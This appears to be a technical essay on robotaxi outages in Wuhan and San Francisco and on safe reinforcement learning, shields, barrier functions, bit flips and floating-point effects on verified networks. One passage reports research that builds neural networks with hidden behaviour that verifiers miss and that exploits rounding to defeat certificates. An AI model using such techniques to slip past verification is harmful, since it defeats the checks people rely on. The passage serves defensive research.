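Jiemian News' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* describes a passenger who was stranded on an elevated section of the Third Ring Road. His trip, which normally takes about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours. After about half an hour, an automated message in the car gave a "network issue" as the cause. Police reported no injuries, although the article mentions videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind.

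Two days after the outage, a city transport official said the authorities would publish the results of their investigation. An industry-wide safety review ended in late June, but neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the cause by late July, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026). In early September, FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported that Baidu had still not explained what triggered the outage or what it had changed. By then, passengers could again order Apollo Go cars in some outer districts.

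Two news articles offer unofficial explanations. *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, states without naming a source that the cars lost contact with Baidu's cloud computers, which triggered a "minimum risk strategy" that stopped them where they were. Analysts in TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China's Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) suggest either a problem with cloud communication or a weakness in the system's algorithms. A lost connection would fit the message that the passenger heard, but it remains a guess.

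The cars would presumably have kept driving without the malfunction, so the recurrence test classifies the case as functional. That classification is incomplete because it omits the decision to stop in the middle lane, which put the passengers in danger. A fallback runs only when something has failed, and the test removes the failure, so the test cannot show whether the fallback's decision was safe.

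The test needs a small change here. The fault that triggered the fallback stays in place, and the question becomes whether the fallback, running as specified on working hardware, would stop the car in the same place again. If the cars lost their cloud connection while their own computers kept working, it probably would, so the lost connection was a functional failure and the stop was a nominal one. But if the malfunction disabled the driving software in the cars, they may have had no better option than to stop, and the failure was functional throughout. The published evidence is not enough to tell which of these happened.

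The earlier formula for harm has the same difficulty. The stop falls under $P(\text{harm} \mid \text{fault})$, the chance that a fault leads to harm. With the same faults, a car that could still reach the hard shoulder would cause less harm than one that stopped in its lane. This term therefore depends partly on the quality of a decision.

The number of cars also matters. The analysts in TechNode suggest that the stopping mechanism may not have allowed for the effect of a large-scale failure on traffic. Drivers can usually get around one stationary car, but the same decision in more than 100 cars can block the roads that rescuers need to reach the passengers. A re-run with a single car would not show this, so the test has to reproduce the rest of the fleet.

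China may soon have a rule about such stops. According to 凤凰网, drafters completed the text of a mandatory national standard on 16 June and submitted it for approval. The draft would require the car to carry out a reasonable strategy using its own systems when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. Stopping in place on a ring road would be hard to defend as reasonable, although the term leaves room for argument.

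### The San Francisco power cut

Robotaxis had also blocked traffic in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, after a fire at a Pacific Gas and Electric substation cut power to more than 130,000 customers. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) reported that the power cut put out traffic lights in several neighbourhoods. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) described videos of Waymo cars standing in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

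GSMinfo's *Згасли світлофори — і роботаксі замерли*, which retells an investigation by the magazine Fast Company, reports that Waymo cars stopped for at least two minutes almost 1,600 times that day. People had to remove about 60 of the cars by hand, and one car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and that they crossed more than 7,000 junctions with dark lights that Saturday. Sometimes, however, a car asks for confirmation before it proceeds, a precaution Waymo introduced when it was operating on a smaller scale. According to Waymo, so many lights were out at once that the requests piled up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

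Waymo reported no fault in the cars. A car without faults that followed the same rules would again ask for confirmation and wait at a dark junction, so the failure is nominal. The remedy is consistent with this classification, because Waymo gave its cars more information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively.

The verdict depends on the length of the queue, because waiting for confirmation is sensible if the answer comes in a few seconds and bad if it takes several minutes. An engineer who re-ran the situation with one car and an idle support team would see nothing wrong. The delay also involves a limit on capacity, which ISO 21448 would treat as a functional insufficiency. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. According to a comment published by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, such gridlock may be hard to clear if the operator treats each car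 as independent.

FintecDaily cites an industry insider who compares the two cities and says the San Francisco cars also stopped under a minimum-risk strategy. Waymo, however, attributes the delays to slow answers from support, not to an emergency response by the cars.

If Baidu's cars did lose their cloud connection, though, the two events were very similar, because in both cities working cars lost an outside service they relied on and stopped in traffic. The classification depends on what counts as the system. If the system is only the car, both stops are nominal safety failures. If it includes the operator's cloud computers, a breakdown there makes the Wuhan outage partly a functional safety failure, while San Francisco's power supply is still outside Waymo's system. If Baidu's computers were working but a public mobile network had failed, both stops would be nominal safety failures under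 either definition.

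## What safe reinforcement learning proves, and what its proofs assume

Safe reinforcement learning tries to prevent unsafe decisions, either by changing how a policy trains or by checking its actions while it runs. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm et al., 2022) groups methods by how strongly they ensure safety. Soft constraints only make unsafe actions less likely, probabilistic guarantees still allow occasional unsafe actions, and hard guarantees allow none during or after training. Most of the field works with soft constraints. The paper's literature search found 620 papers, of which 47 offered hard guarantees.

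### Limits on expected cost

A constrained Markov decision process is an ordinary Markov decision process with a set of cost functions, $C$, added. Kushwaha and Biron (2025), in *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions*, write it as $\langle S, A, R, C, P, \mu, \gamma \rangle$, where $P$ gives the transition probabilities and $\mu$ gives the probability of each starting state. A cost might be 0.1 for every tenth of a second that the car spends too close to the car ahead, and 0 otherwise.

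In the most common version, training looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays below a limit $d$:

$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R_t\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_t\Big] \le d$$

A constraint is easier to set than a penalty in the reward. A designer who uses a penalty, such as the 0.6 in the traffic-smoothing controller, has to guess how large it must be to keep the car at a sensible distance. With a constraint, the designer states how much tailgating is acceptable and the algorithm works out the penalty.

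The guarantee concerns an average, however. Suppose the limit is 0.1 seconds of tailgating per trip, with no discounting. A policy that tailgates for 0.1 seconds on every trip meets the limit. So does a policy that tailgates for ten seconds on one trip in 100 and never on the others, though ten seconds of tailgating is far more likely to end in a crash.

Even the limit on average cost is only a target during training, because the algorithm learns about costs largely by incurring them. Krasowski and colleagues therefore classify these methods as soft constraints. They say the main advantage is that the designer needs no model of the car or the traffic, and they recommend the methods where an unsafe action does no great damage.

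### Shields

A shield can give a much stronger guarantee because it uses information about the environment that is available before training starts. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* gives an algorithm that builds a shield from a specification of what must never happen and an abstraction, which is a coarse model of how the environment can respond to each action.

The paper's running example is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. Water flows out at up to 1 litre per second, and flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while a valve is open. After each switch, the valve has to stay as it is for at least three seconds. The algorithm then takes three steps:

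1. It combines the specification and the abstraction into a game. The environment chooses each new water level, and the controller chooses whether to open or close the valve.
2. It finds the winning region $W$, which contains every state from which the controller can avoid disaster whatever the environment does.
3. In each state, it allows exactly those actions that lead back into $W$.

The tank's game has 602 states. The resulting shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds of inflow could add 6 litres, enough to fill the tank from 94 litres.

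The proof shows that, whatever the policy proposes, the system never breaks the specification and the shield always leaves at least one action available. It also proves that the shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation. Neither result depends on how the policy works, so the guarantee holds from the first random action of training.

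A "preemptive" shield gives the policy a list of allowed actions to choose from, while a "post-posed" shield overrides the policy's choice if it is unsafe. A policy trained under a post-posed shield may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, because the shield blocks them before they have consequences. The shield therefore has to stay in place after training.

The safety guarantee holds only if the environment behaves as the abstraction allows. If it does anything else, the algorithm counts the game as won by the controller. That is a reasonable convention for a proof, since no proof can guarantee safety under behaviour its model excludes, but it can remove the shield's protection when the gauge is faulty. Suppose the abstraction tracks the level litre by litre, and a flipped bit turns a reading of 94 into 30. The real level cannot fall that far in a second, so the abstraction excludes the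 change and the algorithm treats the controller as having won. A shield built exactly this way would then allow every action, including opening the valve over a nearly full tank, when an engineer would want it to raise an alarm.

### Control barrier functions

The tank's shield works on a finite list of states, and Krasowski and colleagues note that the method suits only small lists. Speeds and distances vary continuously, so designers of car and robot controllers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function $h$ of the state $x$ that is zero or negative when the state is safe and positive when it is not. Kushwaha and Biron state the condition it must meet as:

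$$\frac{dh}{dt} \le -\alpha(h(x))$$

Here $\alpha$ is a strictly increasing function with $\alpha(0) = 0$. Well inside the safe set, where $h$ is very negative, the condition allows $h$ to rise quickly. The allowed rate falls to zero as the system approaches the edge, so a system that starts in the safe set and always meets the condition stays there.

The condition is particularly convenient when the command $u$ enters the physics in a simple way, as $\dot{x} = f(x) + g(x)u$. The safe command closest to the policy's proposal $\pi(x)$ is then the solution of a quadratic program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly:

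$$\min_u \|u - \pi(x)\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \nabla h(x)\,\big(f(x) + g(x)u\big) + \alpha(h(x)) \le 0$$

For example, suppose a controller can set the closing speed directly and must keep a gap of at least 10 metres. Let $h$ be 10 minus the gap, and let $\alpha(h) = 0.5h$. The filter then limits the closing speed, in m/s, to half the number of metres by which the gap exceeds 10. The limit is 15 m/s at a gap of 40 metres, 1 m/s at 12 metres and zero at 10 metres. If the policy proposes 3 m/s at 12 metres, the filter reduces it to 1 m/s.

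A real car controls its acceleration, so $h$ also has to allow for braking distance. For most systems, finding a suitable function is the hard part. Krasowski and colleagues warn that it is especially difficult among moving obstacles and that the computation can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. Designers can allow for imperfect knowledge of the physics by adding a disturbance term, if they can bound it.

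### Three ways to correct an action

Krasowski and colleagues describe all the methods with hard guarantees in one framework. Each method has a safety function $\varphi(s,a)$, which equals 1 if the method has verified action $a$ in state $s$ and 0 otherwise. The function may reject some safe actions, but it must never accept an unsafe one. A verified action must also lead only to states with at least one verified action. By induction, a system that starts in a provably safe state can remain safe until the end of the episode.

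The methods differ in what they do about an action that fails the check.

- **Replacement** substitutes another verified action $\psi(s)$. This may be a random choice from the verified actions or a fixed failsafe, such as braking. The car-following failsafe described earlier has this form.
- **Projection** finds the verified action nearest to the original, $\arg\min_{\hat a} \text{dist}(a, \hat a)$ subject to $\varphi(s, \hat a) = 1$. The quadratic program above is an example.
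- **Masking** removes unverified actions before the policy chooses, and rescales the other probabilities so that they add up to 1:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\varphi(s,a)\,\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a'} \varphi(s,a')\,\pi(a' \mid s)}$$

The difference is easy to see with a policy that accelerates at 1 m/s² with probability 60%, holds its speed with probability 30% and brakes at 3 m/s² with probability 10%. If the safety function rejects accelerating, the car behaves as follows:

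| Method | Holds its speed | Brakes |
|---|---|---|
| Masking | 75% | 25% |
| Replacement by a random verified action | 60% | 40% |
| Replacement by braking | 30% | 70% |
| Projection | 90% | 10% |

Every row is equally safe according to the proof. But passengers would notice the difference between rows, and it would also affect the learning algorithm, which learns from the actions the car carries out.

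Krasowski and colleagues compared the methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum upright and steadying a quadrotor that could move only in a vertical plane. They trained with five learning algorithms and ten random seeds for each. The protected policies never broke the safety rules after training had converged, but the unprotected ones still did. On the quadrotor, replacement earned the highest average reward and intervened least often. Adding a penalty whenever the safety function intervened raised the reward further, above the average for the unprotected policies.

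Projection was more troublesome because small numerical errors could leave its optimisation problem without a solution, so it needed a backup. Krasowski and colleagues advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or something similar.

The ranking is tentative, since it comes from two small tasks. The theory predicts no violations, so finding none mainly confirms that the programs implemented the theory correctly. The tests included random disturbances to the quadrotor's motion, but no bit errors in the safety function's inputs.

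### Recent guarantees with weaker models

A hard guarantee needs a model that covers everything the real system might do. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 consists of attempts to relax this requirement.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) probably has the strongest result. Earlier shields usually required the exact transition probabilities that matter for safety. The new shield requires only a set that contains them, so a designer could specify that the leader brakes in the next second with a probability between 1% and 3%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that the shield admits every policy that is safe for all the probabilities in the set, and no others. The designer can also learn the set from samples, but the guarantee then holds only with a stated level of confidence, because the samples may be unrepresentative.

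*ProSh* (2025) uses no model of the environment and relies instead on a "backup critic", a learned estimate of risk. Its guarantee depends on the accuracy of that estimate, so safety again depends on the outcome of training, which is some of the difficulty that shields were meant to avoid. The theory also mainly covers environments without randomness.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that shields are little used because building one takes expertise in formal methods and a lot of engineering. The paper extends the tool Tempest to work with standard learning software. It also supplies ready-made models for a family of simple grid worlds, but a driving team would still have to write its own model of traffic.

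Transition probabilities can represent uncertainty about what other drivers will do, but they account for the shield's computer misreading the speed only if somebody adds that fault to the model.

### What the proofs assume about the machine

The formulas above write $s$ for the state and $a$ for the action, as though the computer's copies were the real things. To carry a proof over to a car, engineers need four further premises:

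- The state that the checker reads is the true state, within stated bounds.
- The checker computes its rule correctly.
- The action that the checker sends is the action that the car takes.
- All of this happens on time.

Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that safety can be decided only if the system observes its state correctly within noise bounds, so somebody has to verify the perception software as well. They also mention that numerical errors can make an action unsafe.

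A proof may assume that the controller reacts continuously, which makes timing easy to overlook. The barrier function in the earlier example allows a closing speed of 1 m/s at a gap of 12 metres. If the program then hangs for three seconds and the car carries on at that speed, the gap shrinks to 9 metres, which is below the limit, even though every command was correct when the program issued it.

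Several methods in the survey relax one of the premises. Some use model predictive control, in which the controller plans several steps ahead, carries out the first step and plans again. Others use reachability analysis, which computes all the states the system could reach.

| Premise | How a method can relax it | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| The state is correct | Output-feedback model predictive control allows for measurement error | The error stays within a stated bound |
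| The computation is correct | The controller follows its previous plan when the optimiser finds no solution | A solution that the optimiser does find is correct |
| The car takes the action | Reachability analysis allows for disturbances to the command | The disturbance stays within a stated bound |
| Everything happens on time | The following-distance rule allows for a response time | No delay exceeds that response time |

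Another method in the survey adds a monitor that compares the system's recent behaviour with the model. If the brakes deliver half the expected force, for example, such a monitor could detect that the car is slowing less than predicted. It can detect a problem only after the behaviour has deviated from the model for at least one step, and the monitor itself has to run correctly.

Limits on expected cost are a partial exception. If the simulator includes sensor noise, the average cost already reflects that noise, without requiring a bound on the error in any single reading. But the average covers only the kinds and amounts of error that occurred in the simulator.

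Nearly all the relaxations in the table replace the assumption of no error with a limit on the error's size. This works well for electrical noise, whose usual size engineers can measure. A flipped bit can produce an error far beyond such limits.

### One wrong bit in the following-distance rule

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, the model of careful driving from Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, includes a formula for the smallest safe gap behind another car:

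$$d_{\min} = \left[ v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{accel}}\,\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\, a_{\text{accel}})^2}{2a_{\text{min,brake}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{max,brake}}} \right]_+$$

The follower travels at $v_r$ and the leader at $v_f$. In the worst case, the leader suddenly brakes at $a_{\text{max,brake}}$. The follower accelerates at $a_{\text{accel}}$ during its response time $\rho$, then brakes at $a_{\text{min,brake}}$. The first two terms are the distance the follower covers before it reacts. The third is its braking distance, and the last is the leader's. The brackets with the plus sign turn any negative result into zero.

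In the proof, the leader brakes harder than the follower, so once the two cars have the same speed, the follower is faster until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars stand still, and the formula keeps it from falling below zero in the second case. Whenever the gap becomes too short, the follower must begin its braking response, which keeps it clear of the leader until the gap is safe again or the follower has stopped. Repeating the argument covers a whole journey. The proof fails if the leader brakes harder than $a_{\text{max,brake}}$ or drives backwards, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state both conditions.

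Suppose that both cars travel at 20 m/s, the response time is 0.5 seconds and the follower accelerates at up to 3 m/s². The follower can rely on braking at 4 m/s², and the leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s². The required gap is:

$$10 + 0.375 + 57.78 - 25 \approx 43.2 \text{ metres}$$

The follower's computer stores its speed as a whole number, and 20 in binary is 10100. If a fault flips the leftmost bit, the number becomes 00100, which is 4. The formula now gives:

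$$2 + 0.375 + 3.78 - 25 \approx -18.8$$

The brackets turn this into a required gap of zero, so a shield that uses the formula will let the policy accelerate at any distance from the leader.

The proof is still valid because it applies to a car that actually travels at $v_r$. Zero is correct for a car travelling at 4 m/s behind a leader at 20 m/s.

If the wrong speed stays in memory, the shield hardly helps even when the leader brakes. Once the leader has stopped, the formula requires a gap of only 6.2 metres, but the car needs 68. At 20 m/s the car covers 6.2 metres in about a third of a second, which is less than its response time. If the policy keeps its speed, the car hits the leader before the brakes come on. As with the stored gap, a brief flip would matter much less than a permanent fault. A memory cell stuck at 0 would make every speed from 16 to 31 m/s read 16 m/s too low.

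The required gap for each possible flip in the stored speed is:

| Value of the flipped bit | Speed read (m/s) | Required gap (m) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 43.2 |
| 1 | 21 | 49.2 |
| 2 | 22 | 55.4 |
| 4 | 16 | 21.7 |
| 8 | 28 | 98.2 |
| 16 | 4 | 0 |

Three of the five possible errors make the car keep a longer gap than it needs. These errors are safer for the car in front, though sudden braking to open a 98-metre gap could surprise the driver behind.

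Designers can widen the bounds to allow for small errors, but large errors would require impractical gaps. If either speed could be wrong by 1 m/s, the required gap would grow from 43 metres to about 52, which is tolerable. Allowing for a follower's speed reading that is 16 m/s too low would require about 169 metres, even when the reading is correct, and other drivers would fill such a gap immediately. Delays also lengthen the gap. If the computer takes a full second to respond instead of half a second, the car needs about 63 metres rather than 43. Engineers usually have better options, such as running the shield on separate hardware with its own speed reading.

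### The network in the proof and the network in the car

A shield leaves the network alone and checks what comes out of it. Researchers in network verification try to prove something about the network itself, for every input in some region. They most often study robustness in classifiers, which are networks that sort images or other inputs into classes. A classifier is robust at an input $x$ if every input within a distance $\varepsilon$ gets the same class:

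$$\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon \;\Rightarrow\; \text{class}(x') = \text{class}(x)$$

Most of these proofs treat the weights as real numbers and the arithmetic as exact. Computers usually work with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of digits, and round after nearly every operation. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the example of $2^{24} + 1 - 2^{24}$, which is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, because the 1 disappears in rounding. The order of the additions can also change the result, and that order may depend on the chip, the software library or chance.

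In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) showed that rounding can make a proof wrong about the program that runs. They trained small networks to classify handwritten digits and photographs, and tested them with MIPVerify, a verifier that should either prove a network robust at an input or produce a counterexample.

For each image, the researchers changed the brightness until the verifier only just certified it. They then used the verifier to find the altered image that came closest to changing the network's answer. Finally, they made tiny random changes to that image's pixels until the running program put it in a different class, even though the verifier had certified that no such image existed.

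Jia and Rinard tried this on 32 images from each of the two datasets, with five ways of carrying out the same network's calculations. They succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases, including 32 of the 64 that used a fast routine with larger rounding errors. A certificate can therefore hold for one software library and fail for another, with the same weights.

Jia and Rinard prefer verifiers that account for rounding and specify which implementations their results apply to. They reject verifying the network for slightly larger changes than necessary and treating the difference as a safety margin, because nothing guarantees that the margin is large enough. Another option is to restrict the network to a coarse grid of values, so that the program can round small errors away completely.

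Szász and colleagues built networks with hidden behaviour that appears only when the computer adds numbers in a particular order or at a particular precision. All the verifiers they tested missed it. They also proved that a verifier can correctly bound a network computed with exact real numbers and still fail to bound the same network as it runs on a computer.

These results involve somebody who is looking for trouble. To find out how much rounding matters without an attacker, Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a verifier that is itself formally verified. It compares the network's margin $m$, the lead of the winning class over another class, with how far that lead could fall:

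$$m(x) > L\,\varepsilon$$

$L$ is an upper bound on how quickly the margin can change with the input. It is usually an overestimate, so one might expect the extra caution to compensate for any rounding error.

With 32-bit numbers, Murray found false certificates for all three ordinary networks he tried, but only for input changes between about $4 \times 10^{-8}$ and $2 \times 10^{-6}$. For changes of the size people normally use, between 0.141 and 0.3, his search found no false certificate for an ordinary test image. With 16-bit numbers, false certificates appeared at changes of up to about $9 \times 10^{-3}$, so the precision of the car's chip can matter.

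Murray then deliberately altered the weights. He added a million to every unit in the last hidden layer and subtracted the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic the two changes nearly cancel, but on a computer the huge numbers cause large rounding errors. The digit classifier still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before. The verifier certified 9,549 images, and at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a network that classifies photographs, at least 7.9% of the certificates were false.

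His own certifier adds a separate allowance for rounding, and it rejected every false certificate he had found. On most of the networks, it rejected few genuine ones. Ordinary rounding therefore looks manageable for small networks, although all of these experiments used classifiers rather than driving policies. A rounding error of a millionth of a metre per second squared in an acceleration command is harmless, but rounding matters more where a tiny difference can decide whether the car brakes. Projection is also sensitive to rounding because it often places the action exactly on the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues suggest projecting to a point slightly inside the edge.

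A computer that rounds correctly is working as designed, so rounding is not a fault. By the recurrence test, an unsafe action caused by rounding is a nominal failure, because the same program would do the same thing on any healthy computer that rounds in the same way. Murray's proof assumes that every operation rounds to the nearest value, as the floating-point standard requires. If a hardware fault flips a bit and changes a weight from 0.5 to $1.7 \times 10^{38}$, that assumption still holds, but the certificate no longer describes the network that is running. If a fault makes the chip multiply wrongly, the assumption is false.

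Even the certifier must be taken partly on trust. Murray checked his mathematics with Rocq, a program that verifies proofs, but the certifier he ran in the experiments is a separate Python program that nobody has verified.

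## Why research has concentrated on decisions

Researchers who prove a policy safe usually assume that the computer running it works correctly, and they rarely explain why. Some of the reasons appear in their papers, but others have to be inferred.

### How the surveys define safety

García and Fernández (2015), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning*, define the field as learning policies that earn a high expected reward in problems where it is also important to perform reasonably or respect safety constraints. They divide the methods into those that change the training objective, for instance by penalising variable results, and those that change how the policy explores, for instance by letting it take advice from a teacher. They treat damage as the result of a bad action, such as a random trial that wrecks the robot.

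Their strictest criterion judges a policy by its worst outcome:

$$\max_\pi \min_{w \in \Omega_\pi} \mathbb{E}_{\pi,w}(R)$$

In an example from an earlier researcher, one policy earns about 311 on average and another about 310, but their worst outcomes are about 44 and 310. The second policy is therefore better under the worst-case criterion. The worst case is taken over $\Omega_\pi$, the set of sequences of states and actions that occur under the policy $\pi$. If a policy always brakes in a certain state and a flipped bit makes the car accelerate there, that sequence is not in $\Omega_\pi$, so even the worst case does not include the fault.

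*A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Yang and colleagues, 2022) collects five definitions of safety. Two, from a dictionary and Wikipedia, amount to protection from danger. The other three are more technical: the system never reaches a state that people have labelled unsafe, it acts as people want, or it can always return to the states it has visited.

None of these definitions excludes faults. A car that hits the vehicle ahead because of a stuck memory cell has reached an unsafe state. Researchers narrow the scope when they turn a definition into a mathematical problem. Gu and colleagues use the constrained Markov decision process described earlier, in which training can change only the policy. They do mention attackers who destroy or take control of a system, and they list "robot safety factors" among the open challenges, which could include failing parts.

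Two other surveys treat broken equipment as a result of bad decisions. Brunke and colleagues want safety during training partly to avoid "costly hardware failures". Kushwaha and Biron describe safe reinforcement learning as a class of problems in which violating a constraint leads to partial or complete system failure. Functional safety deals with the reverse case, in which a broken part leads to dangerous behaviour.

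The surveys' focus on decisions is only weak evidence that faults are neglected, because a survey of decision methods can reasonably leave out hardware. Slooff and colleagues state directly that the effect of fault injection on reinforcement learning "has received little attention", citing reliability studies of learned navigation as exceptions. Authors have an incentive to call their own topic neglected, but the contrast with research on safe reinforcement learning is large. Brunke and colleagues reported in 2021 that this literature had grown from tens of publications to over a thousand in a few years.

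### Robots with broken motors

One kind of hardware fault has attracted a good deal of work in reinforcement learning: a failing motor in a legged robot or a robot arm. Zhang, Wang and Zuo (2026), in *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation*, describe each joint's condition with a number between 0 and 1. They multiply the policy's command by that number:

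$$a^e_t = h_t \odot a_t$$

Here $a_t$ is the command, $h_t$ lists the health of every joint, and $\odot$ multiplies each joint's command by that joint's health. Under torque control, a joint with health 0.3 delivers 30% of the torque the policy commands.

A real robot would not have access to these numbers, so a second network, HealthNet, estimates them from the last ten steps of observations and actions. The policy receives the estimate as an extra input. HealthNet is easy to train in simulation because the researchers choose the true values.

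Zhang and colleagues compared this policy with an ordinary policy and with one trained with weakened joints but no health estimate. The results below are averages over many combinations of weakened joints.

| Simulated task | Ordinary policy | Practice with weak joints only | Practice and health estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged Cassie robot on flat ground (total reward) | 14.89 | 16.86 | 52.14 |
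| Four-legged Go2 robot on flat ground (total reward) | 12.37 | 18.22 | 36.07 |
| Robot arm stacking cubes (success rate) | 12.2% | 11.1% | 27.4% |

Practice alone helped Cassie only slightly and did not help the arm. The gains from the health estimate were large but uneven. On Cassie, the full method earned a higher reward than the ordinary policy in 84.2% of the fault conditions. However, reward does not measure how often the robot fell, and all the tests were in simulation.

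Other groups have tested such policies on real machines. In *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026) trained a separate "expert" network for each type of leg failure. When they switched off both hind legs of a Go2, the robot returned to its starting point on flat ground using only its front legs. *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing* (Gravina, Rossini and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 68-kilogram robot kept walking on flat ground after a knee motor lost power.

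### A model without a computer

These studies deal with faults in the machine that the policy controls. Faults in the computer that runs the policy are harder to include, probably because a Markov decision process does not represent the computer's memory or processor. This explanation is an inference, as the surveys do not give it as a reason for leaving out computing faults. Brunke and colleagues come close to this reason when they write that safety guarantees can be derived only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem.

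With a weak motor, the next state follows this rule:

$$s_{t+1} \sim P(s_t,\; h_t \odot a_t)$$

If a joint's health stays constant, the robot's next state depends only on its present state and the command. Researchers can therefore treat a weak motor as part of the robot's environment, and ordinary training methods still work. They can handle a corrupted sensor reading or a lost command in much the same way.

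A flipped bit in a weight makes the robot carry out $\pi_{\tilde w}(s_t)$ instead of $\pi_w(s_t)$, where $w$ stands for the trained weights and $\tilde w$ for the damaged ones. The size of the mistake depends on all the other weights, which change during training. The same flipped bit could therefore have a different effect after every update, whereas a Markov decision process assumes that the transition probabilities stay fixed while the policy changes.

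There are also far more possible computing faults than motor faults. The Go2 has twelve leg motors. The traffic-smoothing controller described earlier has 12,288 weights between its hidden layers, which at 32 bits each gives 393,216 possible single-bit flips. Turrisi and colleagues used about 4,096 simulated robots for each of their four fault conditions. Using as many for each bit flip would require about 1.6 billion simulated robots.

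Researchers could test a sample of bit flips instead, but the effect of one flip doesn't reliably predict the effect of another. Flipping different bits in the same network weight can produce errors of very different sizes, whereas a motor at 50% strength behaves much like one at 60%.

A robot with a weak knee still has a working computer, which can detect the problem and shift weight to the other legs. But a fault in the policy damages the network that would have to compensate for it.

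Researchers can still add a computer to their tests. Gravina and colleagues trained their policy in an ordinary simulator, then connected it to XBot2, the real robot's communication software. XBot2 ran as a separate process at 1,000 cycles per second, while the policy issued 50 commands per second. This introduced timing effects that they had not explicitly included in training. The simulated robot still climbed stairs and crossed ramps with a dead motor. Researchers can similarly inject bit flips into a finished policy, even if they cannot easily train against all of them. The mathematics explains why most training omits computing faults, but it does not justify omitting them from testing.

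### Standards that already cover faults

Another reason is that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues thought ISO 26262 already dealt well with faults, through failure-rate targets for hardware and systematic processes for software. They therefore worked on decisions, which no standard covered yet.

In *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?*, Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues (2021) doubt that existing standards are enough for systems that use machine learning. They consider ISO 26262 and ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, inadequate, partly because trained networks are not developed from traceable requirements.

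A failure-rate target for a chip also does not account for how the policy responds to a failure. Suppose a car's memory has 100 bit flips in the policy's weights per billion hours of driving. If one flip in 100 leads to a dangerous action, the car takes one dangerous action per billion hours, and if half do, it takes 50. The chip's maker can measure the rate of bit flips, but finding the share that lead to dangerous actions requires testing the policy.

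The standard therefore justifies leaving memory protection and chip failure rates to hardware engineers, but it gives people who train policies much less reason to ignore how a wrong number affects those policies. It is also specific to cars, while much of the research on learned control concerns drones and walking robots.

### Which failures do more harm

Researchers might also concentrate on decisions because they think unsafe decisions cause most of the harm, though this is mostly an inference. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that functional safety is not sufficient and show that bad decisions can be disastrous, but they give no accident figures by cause.

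The robotaxi recalls described earlier are weak evidence for the idea. None of the three recall reports identified a broken component, but a recall deals with a defect that many vehicles share, and a random hardware fault usually affects only one. Recalls would therefore miss many such faults even if they were a common cause of crashes.

Faults will also account for a larger share of fatal accidents as policies improve. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that human drivers are involved in one fatal accident per million hours of driving, and they think society will expect automated cars to reach one per billion. Suppose that hardware and software faults cause one fatal accident per 100 million hours. If the car's decisions are about as dangerous as a human driver's, faults account for about 1% of fatal accidents. If its decisions cause only one fatal accident per billion hours, the same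 faults account for about 91%.

A team whose early prototype still makes frequent mistakes should probably fix those first. The case for this order weakens as the policy approaches the level of safety that would justify putting it on the road.

### Solving the two problems separately

The definition of nominal safety lets researchers study decisions and leave faults to others, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues did. This division of work works well when the hardware corrects a fault before it reaches the policy. For example, if the memory corrects a flipped bit, the people who trained the policy don't need to know about it.

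However, some faults cannot be repaired on the spot, and the controller then has to decide how to carry on. *FT-WBC* (Zhong, Mai et al., 2026) studies this problem on a Go2 with a robot arm on its back. The robot normally leans toward its front left foot to pick up an object near it, but if a motor in that leg has failed, leaning puts more weight on the leg least able to carry it.

One controller uses a network to identify the faulty joint, which took about 0.05 seconds in a demonstration, and a second network to adjust how far the body leans. In one reaching task with the front-left calf motor at a quarter of its strength, this adjustment reduced the faulty leg's share of the load from 30.3% to 20.0%.

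Zhong and colleagues also ran 1,000 randomised trials in simulation. When one leg motor failed completely, the robot avoided falling in 80.8% of trials, averaged across six joints. Without the posture adjustment, the average was 70.3%. With an earlier controller that did not allow for faults, it was about 29%. Better decisions therefore prevented many falls after the same hardware fault.

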